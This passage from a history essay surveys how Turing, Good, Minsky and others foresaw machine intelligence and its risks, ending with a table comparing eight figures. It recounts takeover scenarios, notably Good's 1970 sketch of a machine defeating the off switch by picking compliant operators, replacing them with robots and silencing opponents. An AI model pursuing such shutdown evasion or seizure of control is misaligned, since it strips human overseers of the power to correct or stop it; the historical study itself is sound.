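Alan Turing had the same worry by 1951, five years before the Dartmouth summer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Turing (1951) questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. He proposed to start with a fairly simple machine and educate it. It would play chess, Go and perhaps bridge, and a schoolmaster would teach it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would record its choices and their results, then use the records of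 similar situations to make new choices. In time it would come to find other things desirable because they had often accompanied pleasure.

Samuel later insisted that whoever instructs a machine must understand more than it does. Turing, however, forbade his schoolmaster to know how the machine worked inside, so that nobody could cheat by steering it towards a form its makers had already planned. He would have dropped this rule in early experiments. He also wanted to give each machine a tape of random digits to influence its choices, so that its lessons would not completely determine its behaviour. A machine brought up this way would have preferences that no programmer had written down. Turing's two keys resemble the reward button that worried McCarthy 21 years later, though Turing didn't ask whether the machine might come to control the person pressing them.

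Near the end of the talk, Turing assumed "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible and considered what would follow. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. He said the machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and would soon outstrip people. At some stage, people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing ended his talk with that prediction and left out Butler's remedy. In an 1863 essay that lukeprog quotes, Butler had called for war to the death against machines and the destruction of every one of them.

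In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) quotes another remark of Turing's from 1951, that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing called this a danger that "can give us anxiety". He had thought of a safeguard, but he didn't ask anyone to prepare one. The humiliation seems to have bothered him as much as any harm the machines might do.

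Turing gave no date in the heretical talk, so he is a poor test of how expecting human-level machines soon affects someone. But he needed only one paragraph to reason from a machine that learns to a takeover by machines, and he did so before the term "artificial intelligence" existed.

### Good's dates and prices

Good estimated when an artificial brain would be built and what it would cost, and he revised his estimates in print for over a decade. He lectured at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights in December 1958, and IBM issued the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). If a really useful artificial brain was developed within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. He thought a good enough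 machine might cost $100 million.

In 1962 Good settled on 1978 as his forecast date, at a cost of $10^(8.7 ± 1), or between $50 million and $5 billion. In the reasoning Muehlhauser quotes, Good noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that only the last million of those years were spent in human form. He therefore thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine equal to a baby to cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more than that. Its makers could then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine.

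By 1970 he expected the machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. In 1962 he had thought it was 16 years away and now he thought it was 24, but he did not become less worried.

Good thought a mechanical brain would not be very useful until it was near a critical size, so people might go almost at once from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He argued in the 1959 text that research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. The founders Newell, Simon, McCarthy and Samuel were doing roughly this kind of research, so on Good's reasoning their work was already making the world safer.

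IBM's conduct does not fit well with the idea that sponsors wanted silence. In 1959, the year of the purge that McCarthy remembered, its research centre printed Good's sentence about the extermination of the human race. Few customers would have read a research lecture, and Good had less to lose at IBM than Samuel did because he worked for Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service. Still, someone at IBM must have thought the sentence was acceptable to publish.

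### The intelligence explosion

Six years later, Good made his best-known argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

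The gains might shrink from one round to the next, as they could in von Neumann's version, and Good gave no reason why they wouldn't. The argument also starts from a superhuman machine, so someone could accept it and still expect progress to stop at human level. Good did address this gap. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. He took Bowden's remark as proof that highly intelligent people could overlook the explosion.

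That is useful evidence about the period, because Good was describing firsthand the same failure of imagination that Bostrom later attributed to the founders. But Bowden was not one of them.

Good concluded that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, so he had noticed the silence while the founders were still keeping it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on whether AI could destroy humanity, finds only a hint of possible risks in Good's sentence about docility. His condition is also odd, because a machine that truthfully explains how to control it is already under control in the way that matters most, and nobody could rely on an explanation from a machine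 that isn't docile.

His paper nevertheless opens by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He thought such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the social problems it caused as well as those caused by microbes and people.

Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He valued the machine at a million times that, or one "megakeynes", but warned that the value might be negative ("the sign is uncertain"), since people might become redundant. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, to build it. If the machine were certain to be beneficial, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify spending that much.

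Because the machine might do good or harm, its expected value depends on the odds. Let *p* be the chance that a finished machine does a megakeynes of good, and suppose that otherwise it does equal harm. Its expected value is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1 megakeynes. The machine is worth 0.2 megakeynes if *p* is 0.6, but −0.2 if *p* is 0.4, in which case nobody should build it. Raising *p* from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.02 megakeynes, which is twenty million times the budget Good thought realistic. By his own figures, it would have been worth spending far more than that budget to make the machine slightly more likely to turn out well. But his conclusions in 1965 were about neural networks, memory and language, and he didn't ask for research on control.

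Good came closer to raising an alarm in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), which proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He also explained why Turing's idea of switching off the power might fail. The machine could recommend who its operators should be, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not mind losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people had to watch the machines' motivation, as they do with politicians.

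Even when he raised this alarm, he didn't ask anyone to slow down, and some of what he wrote around it was strangely relaxed. He thought that if unconscious machines replaced everyone, their world would be pointless, with a value of zero, but still better than a society in which most people live in misery. In 1982 he observed that philosophers had not solved the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, and that one could not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve them, as McCarthy had also wanted to do.

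### Minsky changes his tone

Minsky is a better comparison in one respect, because he became more worried while his training and profession stayed the same. In a version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) predicted that "the days of programming as we know it are numbered". Instead of writing out procedures, people would express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and huge intelligent programs would work out the details. Minsky looked forward to this, but he thought it brought "some very serious risks".

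One danger Minsky saw was that people who let a servant choose the means may find out too late that it has misunderstood the goal, perhaps maliciously. He also doubted that people have clear wishes in the first place. They like to say that they know what they want and just can't express it, but he thought no one has a single self with consistent aims. If he was right, better communication would not be enough, because people may have no settled intention to communicate.

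Minsky saw the worst risk in goal-seeking programs that make themselves more powerful by learning. People would be tempted to build them to save the effort of working out their own desires, like someone who uses the first of three wishes to ask what he wants most. "The slightest accident of careless design" in such powerful machines could make them put their goals ahead of ours. Even their good intentions might not help, and he cited Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from themselves.

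Very little of this depended on discoveries made after the 1960s. Minsky illustrated the misunderstood wish with the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, the stories Wiener had used in 1960 and 1964. Wiener had taught at Minsky's institute and published in a journal well known to scientists. Minsky had also described self-improving programs in his 1966 essay. In a line that *The Mind of the Machine* quotes, he called it unreasonable to think that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop".

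Minsky had come to expect that people would instruct computers by stating their intentions instead of writing out every step. A programmer who writes every step chooses the means himself, so he has less reason to fear an absurd one than someone who leaves the means to the machine. This may be why Wiener's old point suddenly mattered to Minsky. A shorter timetable doesn't explain the worry, because his had grown longer, and by 1981 he was quoting McCarthy's range of four to 400 years. The occasion probably helped. He was writing an epilogue to a novel about a frightening presence on a computer network, where the danger was a natural subject and he could speculate more freely than in a grant proposal.

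The 1984 epilogue makes it more likely that Minsky had not thought the problem through in 1966. He already had the parts of the argument then, and when he put them together in 1984 he found them disturbing. But he may instead have followed the reasoning in 1966 and not much minded the conclusion. That would fit his aside about whether people would want to keep control, and his 1994 essay, and it would make the few worried paragraphs of 1984 an exception. Either way, he warned without asking anyone to do anything, so this was again a mention, though a much longer and more worried one.

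### Eight people compared

The table includes Simon but not Newell, because their joint statements would count the same evidence twice.

| Person | Expected date | Superhuman machines foreseen | Danger named | Action urged | Dependent on AI funding | Machine pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | By 1980 | Yes, 1957 | None | None | Yes | Programmed |
| Minsky | 1990s | Yes, 1961 | Loss of control, 1966; misread wishes, 1984 | None | Yes | Programmed, then improves itself |
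| Samuel | None for human level | Only a brain-like machine, which he dismissed | None; he denied it | None | Paid by IBM | Learns, with a programmed goal |
| McCarthy | Perhaps the 1970s; by 1972, in 5 to 500 years | Yes, by 1972 | A machine that controls whoever rewards it, 1972 | Wait | Yes | Programmed, by preference |
| Michie | Published a poll of others | Circulated Good's case | City networks nobody understands, 1973 | Study; audits of programs | Yes | Mostly programmed |
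| Good | 1978, later about 1994 | Yes, 1959 | Extermination, 1959; a machine nobody can switch off, 1970 | The aim of serving people, 1959; an association, 1970 | No | Learns by reward |
| Turing | None in the 1951 talk | Yes, 1951 | Machines take control, 1951 | None | No | Learns by reward |
| Wiener | Not for a long time, if ever | Doubtful | Learning machines with badly stated goals, 1960 | Understanding in step with the machines | No | Learns |

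People who predicted earlier dates were not more worried. Simon's and Good's dates were two years apart, and only Good named a danger. Wiener expected the least of machines but worried the most, and McCarthy and Minsky made their most specific remarks about danger after they had moved their forecasts further into the future. Nor were people who foresaw superhuman machines consistently more worried, since Simon foresaw them without naming a danger and Wiener named one while doubting that they would come.

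Funding is a somewhat better explanation. All three men who did not depend on money for artificial intelligence named a danger, but so did three of the five who did. If three of the eight were picked at random, all three would be among the six who named a danger about 36 per cent of the time (20 of 56 possible picks), so the pattern is weak evidence. Also, no such funding existed in 1951 for Turing to depend on.

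The kind of machine each man pictured looks like a more promising explanation. Turing, Good and Wiener all had learning machines in mind, while Simon mainly had programs that people write. Samuel seems to be an exception, since his machine learned and he saw no danger in it, but his defence rested on having kept the goal out of the learning. The best evidence comes from McCarthy, who in 1972 was calm about machines that people program and uneasy about ones that improve themselves for a reward. Both views came from the same man, with the same laboratory and sponsors, so none of these can explain the difference.

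But a machine can cause concern without being able to learn. Michie's city networks were dangerous because they were complicated. In 1966 a writer named Cade, whom lukeprog quotes, made an argument that doesn't require the machine to learn or disobey. Cade argued that any nation with a superhuman machine would let it make national policy, because limiting what the machine knew would make its advice worse. Other nations would then have to do the same or submit.

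The table also leaves out factors that may have mattered more. Turing, Wiener, Good and, in 1984, Minsky all took stories seriously, while Samuel scoffed at genies. AI researchers had some reason to avoid such stories. Muehlhauser quotes the AI scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". As a statistician, Good could cite science fiction at less risk, and he was used to taking small probabilities seriously. According to a Gizmodo article, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that new evidence could change his mind.

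Eight people are too few to settle these questions, and several of them did not reach their views separately. Good and Michie both had ties to Turing, Michie had circulated Good's paper, and Good mentions in the 1959 text something Wiener had told him. All three men outside the field were also mathematicians who pictured learning machines, so the table can't show which of these facts mattered.

The table also favors people who saw a danger. People remember Turing and Good on this subject because they saw one, while a statistician who expected thinking machines by 1978 and felt fine about it would have left historians little to quote. Licklider is one such outsider on record. He accepted in 1960 that machines would eventually dominate thinking, was not running an artificial intelligence laboratory, and showed no sign of worry. If he were added to the table, three of the four men who did not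 depend on the field's money would have named a danger, compared with three of the five who did depend on it.
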